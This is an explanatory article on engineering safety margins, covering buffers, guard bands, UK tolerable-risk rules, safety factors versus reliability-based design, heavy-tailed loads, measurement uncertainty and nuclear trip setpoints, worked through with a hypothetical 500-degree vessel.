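# Safety margins and buffers: when operating close to a limit is acceptable

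## What limits, margins and buffers are

A safety margin is the distance between where a system is operating and where it would fail or break a rule. Engineers leave a margin between the load on a bridge and the load that would make it collapse, and air traffic controllers leave one between aircraft. Bank regulators and fisheries managers use margins too, and some AI developers now try to keep their models a similar distance from dangerous abilities. Margins cost money because systems are often most profitable when run close to their limits.

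### A vessel that fails above 500 degrees

For example, a chemical plant might have a heated vessel that yields a little more product from the same feed with each extra degree, but fails above 500 degrees. If the owner cares only about output, and the temperature stays exactly where the operator sets it, the best setting is 500 degrees, because any lower setting yields less.

The actual temperature is the setting plus a fluctuation *e*, which we assume is symmetric, as likely to be positive as negative. At a setting of 500, the vessel is too hot whenever *e* is above zero, which is half the time. This is true whether the temperature swings by a tenth of a degree or by 20 degrees, though the larger swings take it much further over the limit. Steadier control reduces the time above 500 only if the operator has lowered the setting.

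The vessel is a simple case of what control engineers call an active constraint. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, defines one as a constraint that should currently be at its maximum or minimum value for the most economic operation. When a goal keeps improving all the way to a constraint, the best solution lies on the constraint. This is common in design problems because what the designer wants often rises or falls steadily in one direction, according to *Design Optimized*, the companion site to a textbook on engineering design. Chemical plants usually have several limits at once, and there the economic optimum generally lies where limits intersect, according to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*. Process engineers call the distance by which the operator then retreats "back-off".

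The active constraint can change from day to day. In one of Skogestad's examples, an operator wants as much gas as possible from a well and keeps opening the feed valve. Eventually either the well pressure falls to 170 bar, below which the reservoir may be damaged, or the downstream compressor reaches full speed. The control system must detect which limit is reached first and hold the plant there.

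Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty*, modelled the manufacture of a copy of an antibody drug, where the optimum and the limit coincide. Regulators require the share of a certain sugar pattern on the antibody to stay within a range, and in this example the most profitable share, 35%, is also the lowest permitted. The manufacturer must reject anything below it. When a controller targeted 35%, the share often fell below the limit. Adding a filter that predicted violations and corrected for them made the violations less severe, but they remained frequent because the filter could not predict every disturbance. The violations stopped when the researchers also added a margin by capping the cells' glucose consumption about 6% below the rate that corresponds to 35%.

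However, the margin was so wide that it added more loss by keeping operation away from the optimum than it saved by preventing violations. Counting both kinds of loss, the average was 1.43 with the controller alone, 1.06 with the filter, and 1.28 with the filter and the margin. Weighing the two against each other is sensible when a violation spoils product, but it would be strange when a violation could burst a vessel.

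### The terms, on the vessel's scale

Suppose the operator works down from the limit of 500 degrees. The figures are invented, but the order of the steps is the usual one. The thermometer may read up to 5 degrees low, so the highest reading she will accept is 495. After the automatic cut-off shuts the burner, the hot walls warm the contents by another 10 degrees, so the cut-off has to act at a reading of 485. Ordinary swings reach 15 degrees, so she sets the vessel to 470 to keep them from tripping the cut-off.

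| Term | Meaning | On the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The value beyond which one expects harm or failure, or which a rule forbids anyone to pass | 500 degrees |
| Operating point | Where the system actually is at a given moment, on the same scale as the limit | The temperature now, say 466 |
| Margin | The distance between the operating point and the limit, whatever its cause | 34 degrees at that moment |
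| Buffer | A part of the margin that someone has deliberately set aside for a stated uncertainty, delay or loss | 30 degrees: 5 for the thermometer, 10 for the delay, 15 for the swings |
| Guard band | The gap between the limit and the highest reading anyone will accept, left because readings are uncertain | 5 degrees, from 495 to 500 |
| Trigger | A reading, chosen in advance and short of the limit, at which a stated action must begin | 485, where the burner shuts off |
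| Overshoot | How far the system travels past the trigger before the action takes effect | 10 degrees |
| Safety factor | The ratio of a thing's strength to the load its designer expects it to carry | 3, if the walls can hold 60 bar and the expected pressure is 20 |

A margin is easy to confuse with a buffer, which is only the part of the margin kept deliberately for safety. At 466 degrees the vessel has a margin of 34, but the operator planned only 30 of it, and the other 4 are luck. If the yield peaked at 460, the owner would run the vessel there for profit alone, with a margin of 40 degrees and no buffer. That margin would protect the vessel as well as any other while it lasted. But if a new catalyst moved the peak to 490, the owner would raise the temperature to match and lose most of the margin without ever deciding to give up safety.

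The safety factor differs from the rest because it multiplies. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), a philosopher's account of engineering practice, distinguishes additive margins, such as the minimum distance between two aircraft, from safety factors, which are ratios. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 is calculated to bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice, so the absolute reserve grows with the load. Ratios also need a scale with a true zero. Dividing 500 by 470 gives 1.06 in Celsius, but the same two temperatures in kelvin give 1.04, so a safety factor on the vessel's temperature would depend on which temperature scale is used.

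Guard bands come from the testing of instruments and parts. NI's *Calibration Services Guard Band Implementation*, a page from an instrument maker, defines one as the offset between the specification limit and the limit for accepting a result. Triggers have a legal definition in at least one industry. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the US rule for nuclear reactors, requires the operator to set automatic protective devices so that their action corrects the situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. Each setting must therefore allow for any overshoot after the action starts.

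### Limits differ in kind

The vessel's 500 degrees is a physical limit. Suppose an inspector's certificate also forbids running it above 480. At 470 the vessel has a margin of 10 degrees to the rule and 30 to failure, so a manager told of "a 10-degree margin" needs to know which limit is meant. Rules are often set short of the physical limit so that breaking one is a warning rather than a disaster. The consequences can still be serious. If a US power reactor passes one of its safety limits, the operator must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and look for the cause, and may not restart until the Commission agrees.

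Some physical limits need no margin. A valve cannot open beyond 100%, so nothing goes wrong if it stays there. Roffel and Chin, in *Constraint control*, use "hard constraint" both for limits that a plant should not violate for operational reasons and for limits that it physically cannot violate, but only the first kind calls for a margin.

Limits can also be sharp or gradual. The vessel's limit is sharp because 499 degrees does no harm and 501 destroys it. Many poisons have more gradual limits. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explained how it makes decisions in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which describes the two kinds of exposure limit then in force. For a substance with a threshold, officials took the highest exposure at which studies had observed no harm and applied uncertainty factors to reach a level where they judged the risk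 to workers minimal. For a substance with serious effects and no identifiable threshold, they set a maximum at what was reasonably practicable in the work where exposure was hardest to control, and employers had to go as far below it as they reasonably could. An employer just under this second kind of limit had only matched what was practicable in the most difficult case.

Limits also differ in whether a system can recover after crossing them. Skogestad's second example is a cow barn with a fan and a small heater. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million, but on a very cold day the controller slows the fan to keep the barn from freezing and lets the gas rise past that limit. At 3,000, where the cows would fall ill, the fan speeds up again whatever the temperature. The barn can exceed the lower limit for a while, with some loss, and then return below it. Wang and colleagues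 use this property to adjust the margin, tracking the losses from violations and from caution and minimizing their sum. Nobody can tune a margin that way when a system can cross the limit only once, so the operator of the vessel has to get the margin right without ever having seen the failure.

### Tolerable is not the same as acceptable

Degrees cannot be used to compare a vessel with a quarry, so HSE also uses a scale of risk, which for fatal accidents is an individual's chance of death per year. It divides the scale into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Those in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", meaning that people generally regard them as insignificant. Those in the middle region are tolerable, which HSE distinguishes from acceptable. Society is willing to live with a tolerable risk for some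 benefit, on the understanding that the risk is worth taking and that someone is controlling it properly. This willingness depends on someone assessing the risk, keeping it as low as is reasonably practicable, and reviewing it periodically.

HSE sets the upper limit of the tolerable region at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for people outside the workplace who are exposed to a risk by others for society's wider benefit. The boundary with the broadly acceptable region is 1 in a million per year for both groups. For a single major industrial site, the estimated frequency of an accident killing 50 or more people should also not exceed 1 in 5,000 per year.

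These figures are less strict than they look. According to the consultancy Risktec, the 1 in 1,000 limit was based on roughly the risk that high-risk groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced, and is quite lenient for oil and gas installations. HSE itself wrote that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 in British construction and 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work, and even the higher of these was about a thirteenth of the limit. HSE also meant the figures as guidelines to be used with common sense. Industry has adopted them widely, and some practitioners object to how they are now used, including Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. HSE still relies on the framework and describes its principles as unaltered. In 2025, while reviewing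 its guidelines for inspectors, it wrote that it had no intention of changing those principles.

Most of the control on risk comes from a duty that applies even below the limit. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act, those who create a risk must protect people from it "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts defined that phrase in *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* (1949) as a comparison between the risk and the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The employer may stop reducing the risk only when the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to it.

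Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the gross disproportion test can require an employer to spend more on a safety measure than its benefit is worth. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. Suppose a new guard would cut the yearly risk of death by 1 in 10,000 for each of 100 workers. It would prevent a hundredth of a death per year, which is worth £10,000. An employer who balanced costs against benefits would refuse to pay £11,000 a year for the guard. Under the gross disproportion test that refusal would be very hard to defend, because the cost exceeds the benefit by only a tenth and the test requires a wide margin. HSE sets no fixed multiple, and the required margin depends on the circumstances. HSE does not accept an employer's inability to afford the measure as an excuse.

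The profit motive gives the owner of the vessel a reason to keep moving towards 500 until something stops him. But the law requires him to keep moving away from it until the next step would cost far more than it is worth, so operating just inside the limit is not enough by itself to meet his duty.

### Margins among the other ways of being safe

A margin is only one means of protection, and often not the best one. Hansson lists four strategies in general use across engineering, and all of them apply to the vessel. Inherently safe design, which Hansson gives as the recommended first step, removes the hazard, for example by choosing a reaction that works at 200 degrees. Safety factors make the vessel stronger than its load requires. Negative feedback shuts the system down when something fails or the operator loses control, as a steam boiler's safety valve does when the pressure climbs too high.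 Multiple independent barriers, such as a blast wall around the vessel and a rescue crew behind the wall, are each meant to work if the one before has failed.

Engineers have reasons to add spare strength even when they can calculate the load. Hansson reports the standard list of what safety factors are meant to cover: higher loads or worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of the failure, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Engineers can often describe the first two with probabilities, though data are scarce for the extreme cases, which are the ones that matter. The other three are mistakes in the calculation or in what it is based on, and it is hard to include in a calculation the chance that the calculation itself is wrong.

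Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder whose design is practically unsinkable, according to a risk analysis. Lifeboats would cost more than a thousand million dollars per life saved, and that money could save many more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the outcome may be disastrous if the analysis is wrong. The argument is persuasive about lifeboats, but it doesn't establish how much protection is enough, since the analysis might be wrong about a second set too. Taken alone, the gross disproportion test would seem to let the builder leave out even the first set. HSE avoids that result because it first expects employers to adopt established good practice as a minimum, whatever the specific risk estimates, and a ship without lifeboats would not meet that minimum.

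Established practice is less helpful if the vessel is the first of its kind. Anyone who wants to run it at 470 degrees, or closer to the 500-degree limit, then has to justify each part of the 30-degree buffer by explaining how they know the distance to the limit, what stops the heating in time, and what reserve covers the rest.

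## How large a margin should be

Engineers decide how large a margin should be in two main ways. The older way is to multiply the expected load by a fixed safety factor and build to the result. The newer way is to choose an acceptable probability of failure and calculate the strength needed to stay below it. Most modern building codes combine the two, but engineers and philosophers still disagree about whether probabilities alone would be enough to set a margin.

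### Safety factors in use

The general safety factor for large passenger aircraft in the United States is 1.5. The rules, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Aeronautics and Space*, define the "limit load" as the greatest load that the designer expects in service. The structure must carry that load without harmful permanent deformation, and 1.5 times that load for at least three seconds without failing.

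For spacecraft, NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) sets different minimum factors for different materials.

| Structure | Minimum factor against breaking |
|---|---|
| Passenger aircraft, general rule | 1.5 |
| Spacecraft, metal | 1.4 |
| Spacecraft, composite of uniform thickness | 1.4 or 1.5, depending on how the project tests it |
| Spacecraft, composite at joints and changes of thickness | 2.0 |
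| Robotic spacecraft, glass that the project has tested under load | 3.0 |
| Robotic spacecraft, unpressurised glass checked only by calculation | 5.0 |

Engineers need a larger safety factor when they know less about a part's strength or the stresses on it. Stresses around a joint in a composite are hard to calculate. Glass always contains flaws, and its strength depends on moisture and on how long the stress lasts. Testing an unpressurised pane lowers the required factor from 5 to 3 because the engineer then knows more about that pane. A project can't skip testing just by using a larger factor, and NASA's factors apply only where the loads are well defined. Outside such conditions the ratio may mean little, as with the "safety factor" that managers claimed for the space shuttle's eroding seals before the loss of Challenger.

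Each safety factor also guards against one kind of failure. A part may need one factor against permanent bending and another against fatigue, as Hansson notes. Teichgräber (2024) reports in *On the edge of structural code development*, a doctoral thesis on building codes, that the load on the stone in ancient Greek temples and Roman bridges was a tenth or a hundredth of what would crush it. That safety factor guarded against crushing, but the stability of these buildings depended on their shape. Builders who tried new shapes, as in Gothic churches, often needed several attempts before one stayed up.

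Safety factors come largely from experience and compromise. In the early 20th century the British factor for reinforcing steel was 2.0. In 1939 the British Standards Institution lowered it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension because the war had made steel scarce. Afterwards engineers judged the lower values reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both. According to the bridge magazine Aspire (2008), American code writers also chose their bridge factors subjectively, and the bridges proved safe, but nobody could say how safe. Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, a volume of collected work on structural reliability, explains that because most structures never collapse, engineers generally don't learn how much reserve strength the structures had.

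### From a ratio to a probability

A safety factor compares a single strength with a single load, but both can vary. Suppose a steel hanger holds up a walkway. Engineers usually write R for the hanger's strength and S for the load on it. The margin is M = R − S, and the hanger fails when M is zero or less. *Reliability Analysis Principles*, part of a model code from the international Joint Committee on Structural Safety, defines the margin the same way.

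Assume that R and S are independent and that each follows a normal distribution, with means μR and μS and standard deviations σR and σS. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is μR − μS. Its variance is σR² + σS², because the uncertainties add even though the quantities subtract. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

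β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The hanger fails if M falls β or more standard deviations below its mean. This happens with probability Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x.

Suppose the mean strength is 150 kilonewtons and the mean load is 100, so the safety factor is 1.5. If both standard deviations are 10, the standard deviation of the margin is √200, or about 14.1. Then β is 50/14.1, or about 3.5, and the chance of failure is about 2 in 10,000. Now suppose the steel is less consistent and the crowds are less predictable, so the standard deviations are 25 for strength and 20 for load. The standard deviation of the margin rises to 32, β falls to about 1.6, and the chance of failure rises to about 6 in 100, nearly 300 times higher, although the safety factor is still 1.5. To reduce the chance of failure to 2 in 10,000 with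 these standard deviations, the designer would need a mean strength of about 213 kilonewtons, which is a safety factor of 2.1.

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper published by the American Society of Civil Engineers, proposed replacing the safety factor with the probability of failure. It argued that because strength and load both vary, their ratio varies too, so a single value of that ratio has no engineering significance beyond indicating where the spread lies.

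Vrouwenvelder (2014) points out in *Reliability based structural design* that such a probability has to refer to a period of time. A walkway is more likely to carry an extreme crowd at some point in 50 years than in a single year.

Probabilities can also show that a margin is wastefully large. Thoft-Christensen considers a column that supports six floors, each of which carries its maximum load 1% of the time. If the floors are independent and their loads change every hour, the chance that all six reach their maximum together at any time in 50 years is about 1 in a million. Designing the column for the sum of the six maximums would mean paying for strength that will almost certainly never be needed. But the saving depends on the floors being independent. If one tenant rents the whole building and fills every floor with filing cabinets, the column may well have to carry all six maximums at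 once.

### How building codes combine the two methods

Few engineers calculate β for every beam. Instead, design codes give them partial factors, which are separate safety factors for each type of load and material. Code writers can choose these factors so that ordinary designs come close to a target β. In the Eurocodes, Europe's common structural standards, the target is 3.8 over 50 years (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023, *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*). This corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

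The engineer starts with cautious figures called characteristic values. For most materials, the characteristic value is a strength that only 5% of specimens would fall below. For wind and snow, it is a load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year. The engineer then multiplies each load by its partial factor, divides the strength by its own partial factor, and checks that the reduced strength is at least as great as the increased load.

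Suppose a beam carries a permanent load of 60 kilonewtons and a variable load of 40 kilonewtons from people and furniture. The load factors are 1.35 for permanent loads and 1.5 for variable ones, so the design load is 1.35 × 60 + 1.5 × 40 = 141 kilonewtons. The partial factor is 1.3 for timber and 1.0 for steel, so a timber beam would need a characteristic strength of 183 kilonewtons and a steel beam 141.

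Steel has a reserve even with a partial factor of 1.0, because its characteristic strength is set so low that only about 1 specimen in 10,000 would fall below it. Köhler and colleagues also assume that steel beams can bear about 15% more in bending, on average, than the standard formula predicts. Anyone who compared the two materials by their partial factors alone would badly misjudge which had the larger reserve.

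Designs that follow the code exactly can still differ greatly in safety. Köhler and colleagues calculated the reliability index β for 810 design cases, covering the main building materials and two types of foundation. Each country chooses one of three formulas for combining loads. The average β was 3.74 with one formula and 3.51 and 3.48 with the others. With the first formula, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 8 in 1,000 and about 3 in a million.

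One cause of this spread is that the code applies the same factor of 1.5 to wind, snow and floor loads, although some are much harder to predict than others. The researchers fitted separate factors and got 1.60 for floor loads, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, while the factor for permanent loads fell to 1.19. These factors roughly halved the standard deviation of β, from 0.46 to 0.24. The researchers regard the new values as preliminary. If the 40 kilonewtons in the example were snow on a roof, the new factors would raise the design load from 141 to 165 kilonewtons.

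The target also applies to individual parts, and a structure can be less safe than its parts. ReLUIS's *Structural reliability and redundancy factor for bridge* (2025), from an Italian network of engineering laboratories, calls this the "code paradox". It arises when parts are brittle or the load has no alternative path. For example, a chain of ten links fails if any link does. If each link just meets the target of 7 in 100,000 and the links fail independently, the chain has a failure probability of about 7 in 10,000, and its β is only 3.2. ReLUIS proposes an additional factor on strength to make up the difference.

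Aviation has begun to link its safety factors to probabilities too. A rule added in 2024 covers failures of aircraft systems that affect the loads on the structure. The safety factor required for the rest of the flight depends on how likely the failure is and how long the aircraft would spend in that condition. For failures more frequent than 1 in 1,000 flight hours, the full 1.5 applies. If a failure would bring the factor below 1.25, the aircraft must alert the crew to the failure.

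### Whether probabilities can replace safety factors

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, argue that the two methods are complementary. They think probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging the effect of safety measures, but that engineers cannot do without safety factors. Combined with Hansson's earlier account of safe design, their argument has roughly four premises:

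1. A safe design has to protect against all serious sources of failure, including wrong theories, unknown failure mechanisms and human error.
2. Some of these sources have no meaningful probability.
3. A calculated probability of failure covers only the sources that the analyst has included.
4. A safety factor adds strength that can help whatever the source of the problem.

If all four are true, a design can meet its target probability and still lack protection that a safety factor would have given it.

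Most of the disagreement is about whether every source of failure can be given a meaningful probability. Hansson gives the example of drivers who drove faster or braked later once they had better brakes. Engineers could not have reliably estimated the probability of that reaction in advance. A mistake in the calculation itself, which Hansson's lifeboats guard against, is even harder to allow for.

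Vrouwenvelder's reply is probably the best. He agrees that engineers usually have too little data to treat these probabilities as observed frequencies. Reliability engineers therefore treat them as Bayesian degrees of belief, which a person can hold on little evidence and revise as more comes in. The designer has to choose some strength anyway. Someone who raises a safety factor from 1.5 to 2 because the theory seems shaky has already judged how wrong the theory might be, and stating that judgement as a probability lets other people examine it.

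This reply works well for imperfect theories. Engineers can test real beams, divide the actual strength by the predicted strength, and include the spread of that ratio in the calculation. Köhler and colleagues put the spread at 5% for steel beams in bending and 20% for piled foundations.

The reply is much weaker for failure mechanisms nobody has thought of, because there are no tests to compare with. An engineer could still allow a 1 in 10,000 chance for "something else", but that guess alone would exceed the Eurocode target of about 7 in 100,000. Vrouwenvelder seems to accept part of this. He separates hazards that engineers have dealt with from those they have overlooked and those they could not have foreseen. He thinks the Bayesian approach could in principle cover every uncertainty, but notes that engineers also still rely on robust design and quality assurance.

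A safety factor protects against an error only if it adds enough strength to cover it. A factor of 1.5 will save a beam that is 30% weaker than calculated, but not one whose builder left out half the reinforcement. Thorburn and MacArthur, two engineers commenting on the European codes, considered gross errors in design or construction the greatest risk to the public. They thought adjusting partial factors mostly affects cost and how well a building serves its users. Having a second engineer check the drawings would do more to guard against missing reinforcement than a larger factor or a higher β.

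Doorn and Hansson are therefore right that a calculated probability is not enough, but a safety factor gives only limited protection against the unknown. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes such rules as ways to reach a decision from incomplete data, not as criteria for whether the decision is right. NASA uses them this way. It keeps fixed factors because experience has shown they are adequate, and it considers, case by case, proposals to use probabilities.

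### When extreme loads are common

The formula for β uses only means and standard deviations, so it can be misleading when a load has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the hanger's strength is exactly 150, and the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 14.1. β is again about 3.5, and if the load is normally distributed, the chance of failure is again about 2 in 10,000. If the load has the same mean and standard deviation but follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of a heavy tail, β is unchanged but the chance of failure is about 44 in 10,000.

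Extra strength also reduces the chance of failure much less when the load has a heavy tail. If the load is normally distributed, raising the strength from 150 to 200 makes failure more than 100 million times less likely. With the heavy tail, the chance falls only from 44 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. Reducing it to 2 in 10,000 would take a strength of about 243, or a safety factor of 2.4. Some loads have tails so heavy that their true standard deviation is infinite. For these loads, β has no meaningful value, although an engineer would still get a number by putting a finite set of measurements into the formula.

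Reliability engineers know this. They usually calculate the probability of failure from the distributions they consider appropriate, then convert it into the β that would give the same probability under a normal distribution. The heavy-tailed hanger has a β of only 2.6 by this method. For extreme wind, snow and floor loads, Köhler and colleagues use a Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the normal.

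Choosing which distribution to use is difficult. Hansson uses the term "distribution arbitrariness" for the problem of having too few measurements to tell two candidate distributions apart. The two may give nearly the same probabilities for ordinary values but very different ones for extreme values. He considers this problem a major reason engineers often use safety factors even for ordinary variation in loads and materials.

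But the hanger already had a safety factor of 1.5, and that did not protect it from the heavy tail either. An unknown tail is a reason for a larger margin whichever method the designer uses. Restricting the load may be better still, for example with a turnstile that limits how many people can be on the walkway at once.

### Reserves that nobody has measured

Structures in rich countries rarely collapse. According to Thoft-Christensen, structural failures in Britain in the early 1970s killed about 14 people a year, about half of them during construction. This record suggests that some margins are larger than necessary, and cutting them would save money and materials.

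Beal, a practising structural engineer, compared reducing the safety factors in design codes to tiptoeing towards the edge of an overgrown cliff. The first steps are safe, but nobody knows exactly where the edge is. A mistake may not show for many years, because buildings take time to meet their full design loads, and by then builders may have built many thousands to the new standard. The savings also shrink with each reduction, because other requirements, such as limits on how far a floor may sag, increasingly determine how much material a building needs.

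British engineers cut the safety factor for reinforcing steel in 1939 and later judged the lower values reasonable, which suggests that the old factor of 2.0 had some room in it. This is only weak evidence against Beal, because it tells us little about whether the next cut would be safe. A good record is also limited evidence, because a real increase in failures can be too small to notice. Köhler and colleagues note that after roughly 20 years of the Eurocodes, nobody has reported more failures as a result of using any of the three load formulas. The average β is 3.74 for the safest formula and 3.48 for the least safe. Members with those values have failure probabilities of about 9 and 25 in 100,000 over 50 years. If failures are spread evenly over time, the less safe formula would produce only about six extra failures per 100,000 members in 20 years. Investigators could easily miss these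 among failures with other causes, so we can't conclude from the record that the less safe formula has margin to spare.

A reserve can also disappear without anyone changing a safety factor. Teichgräber studies what he calls hidden safety in the Eurocodes, including their standard models of wind and traffic loads. Suppose a simple wind model overstates the load by 20%. A designer who applies a factor of 1.5 to its result is building to 1.8 times the true load. If a colleague switches to an accurate model and keeps the factor of 1.5, the ratio falls to 1.5. Losing that reserve makes the design less reliable, but the better model also reduces uncertainty, which makes it more reliable, and either effect could be larger. Teichgräber proposes adjusting the partial factors whenever a more advanced model replaces a standard one, so that the two effects balance.

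Engineers have a better case for a smaller factor when they can examine the structure. Smith and Kalorkoti (2025), in *Appraising factors of safety in existing engineered structures*, set out a three-step method for deciding when a lower factor is justified, partly to avoid needless strengthening or demolition. Engineers can measure the dimensions and steel of an existing bridge instead of assuming the worst. But the measurements may be disappointing. In one of Vrouwenvelder's examples, inspectors examine a crack in a steel structure after ten years. The reliability index, β, rises at first because they now know more, but the crack is worse than expected, and some years later β is lower than originally calculated.

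## Measuring the distance to a limit

Every measurement differs somewhat from the true value. This rarely matters far from a limit, but if a vessel's limit is 500 degrees and its thermometer shows 499, the true temperature may be 497 or already 501. The operator can't say how much margin she has until she knows how wrong the reading could be.

### A reading just under the limit

Engineers can use JCGM 106 when measuring the distance to a limit. It is an international guide to measurement that appears in OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). OIML is an intergovernmental body that harmonises the rules for measuring instruments.

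The guide describes the doubt about a reading by its standard uncertainty, u, the standard deviation of the values the true temperature might have. Suppose u is 2 degrees for the vessel's thermometer, and the operator knew nothing useful about the temperature before she looked. The true temperature then roughly follows a normal distribution centred on the reading, y. The chance that the vessel is within the limit, T, is Φ((T − y)/u), where Φ is the function used in the reliability calculations.

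| Reading | Distance below 500, in standard uncertainties | Chance that the vessel is above 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 50% |
| 499 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 498 | 1 | 16% |
| 496 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 495 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 494 | 3 | 0.1% |

An operator who accepts every reading up to 500 may therefore be accepting an even chance of being over the limit. To avoid this, she can leave a guard band by setting a lower acceptance limit and acting on any reading above it. A common width is twice the standard uncertainty, which puts the acceptance limit at 496 and keeps the risk at or below 2.3% for any reading she accepts. The 5-degree guard band in the earlier example is a little stricter.

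Prior knowledge of the vessel changes these figures. Suppose long experience shows that the temperature at this burner setting averages 490, with a standard deviation of 4. A reading of 496 is then more likely to be too high than too low. Combining the reading with this history gives a best estimate of about 494.8, and the chance of being over the limit falls from 2.3% to about 0.2%. But this calculation assumes that the vessel is behaving as it did before, which is one of the things the thermometer is there to check.

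### False acceptance and false rejection

The operator can make two mistakes. A false acceptance is accepting a reading when the vessel is over the limit, and a false rejection is rejecting one when the vessel is within it. With a given thermometer, she can make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common.

With no guard band, a vessel at 501 degrees passes 31% of the time, and one at 499 fails 31% of the time. With the acceptance limit at 496, the vessel at 501 passes 0.6% of the time, but the one at 499 fails 93% of the time.

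False acceptance and false rejection usually harm different people. OIML calls the chance of false acceptance the consumer's risk, because the buyer often bears the cost of a bad item that passed, and the chance of false rejection the producer's risk, because the producer cannot sell a good item that failed. At the vessel, false acceptance endangers the workers and neighbours, while false rejection reduces the owner's yield. An owner who chooses the guard band alone and considers only his own losses will make it too thin. The guide gives the mathematics for either choice but treats the choice as a matter of business or policy.

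Sometimes the guard band belongs on the other side of the limit. Police want to be nearly certain that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. In one of the guide's examples, the speed limit is 100 kilometres per hour and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% confident, the police should issue tickets only for readings of 107 or more. A driver measured at 105 was probably speeding but gets no ticket. This is reasonable for a penalty, but it would be dangerous for a vessel that fails suddenly, because an inspector who demanded the same confidence before acting would let the owner carry on until the thermometer showed 506.

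A better thermometer makes both mistakes rarer. If the standard uncertainty falls from 2 degrees to 1, a guard band of twice the uncertainty puts the acceptance limit at 498. An accepted reading still carries a risk of at most 2.3%, but a vessel at 495 now fails about 0.1% of the time, down from 31%. The owner can also run the vessel up to 2 degrees hotter, and most would.

### Random error and bias

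These calculations assume that the thermometer is as likely to read high as low. OIML makes it a condition of the method that the user has already corrected for every significant systematic effect they know about. The method can't account for unnoticed ones.

Each reading is the sum of the true temperature, a constant bias, and a random error that varies between readings. If the operator averages n readings with independent random errors, the standard deviation of the random part falls from σ to σ/√n. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, because every reading contains the same bias.

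Suppose she takes 16 readings, each with a random error of 2 degrees. The average has a random error of only half a degree, so she shrinks the guard band to 1 degree and accepts an average of 499. But the thermometer sits in a cool spot and reads 3 degrees low, so the vessel is at about 502 and almost certainly over the limit. With a single reading and the original 4-degree guard band, the highest reading she could have accepted was 496. The vessel would then have been at about 499, with a 31% chance of being over. That risk is still bad, but the extra readings made it worse because she used them to justify shrinking a guard band that partly covered the bias.

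Averaging can conceal real changes. If a vessel's temperature swings during an hour of readings, averaging them gives a good estimate of the mean temperature, but the vessel fails at the peak temperature.

To find a bias, the operator needs a comparison that does not share it, such as a calibrated reference or an instrument that works on a different principle. A second thermometer of the same make in the same cool spot would give the same wrong reading as the first.

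### From the safety limit to normal operation

Nuclear plants divide the whole distance to a limit into steps. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), endorses an industry standard that separates a reactor's safety limit from the setting that triggers its automatic protection. The last column of the table applies the same steps to the vessel.

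| Step | What it is | What the gap to the next step covers | On the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The value that the plant must not exceed | What happens after protective action begins, including delay | 500 |
| Analytical limit | The value at which the safety analysis assumes that protective action begins | Instrument error, including drift between calibrations | 490 |
| Limiting trip setpoint | The setting closest to the analytical limit that still allows for instrument error | Any extra margin that the plant chooses to add | 485 |
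| Nominal trip setpoint | The setting that technicians aim for | Ordinary swings, which would otherwise trip the reactor needlessly | 485, with no extra margin |
| Normal operation | Where the plant runs | | 470 |

Engineers calculate the allowance for instrument error from its separate sources. For each random source, they need a range that they are 95% confident contains 95% of the errors. The confidence requirement is necessary because they estimate the range from a limited number of tests, and a small sample can make an instrument look steadier than it is. If they have too few data to meet this requirement, they must use a bounding value and document the reason for it.

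Independent random errors partly cancel, so engineers usually combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root. They have to add biases in full, because biases do not cancel. For example, a sensor may have a random error of up to 3 degrees, its electronics a random error of up to 4, and the reading a possible bias of 2. The allowance is then √(3² + 4²) + 2 = 7 degrees. Treating the bias as random would give only 5.4.

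The right treatment isn't always clear. NRC describes a long discussion between its staff and others about a sensor that may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months, in a plant that calibrates it every 24 months. If the drift in each six-month period is independent of the others, the total is 0.25% × √4 = 0.5%. If the sensor keeps drifting in the same direction, the total is 0.25% × 4 = 1%.

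Early plants often chose trip settings badly. According to ISA (2000), the automation society behind the standard, some set the trip at the limit itself, which left no room for error. Others set it so near the end of the instrument's range that drift carried the setting outside that range, and the trip could no longer work.

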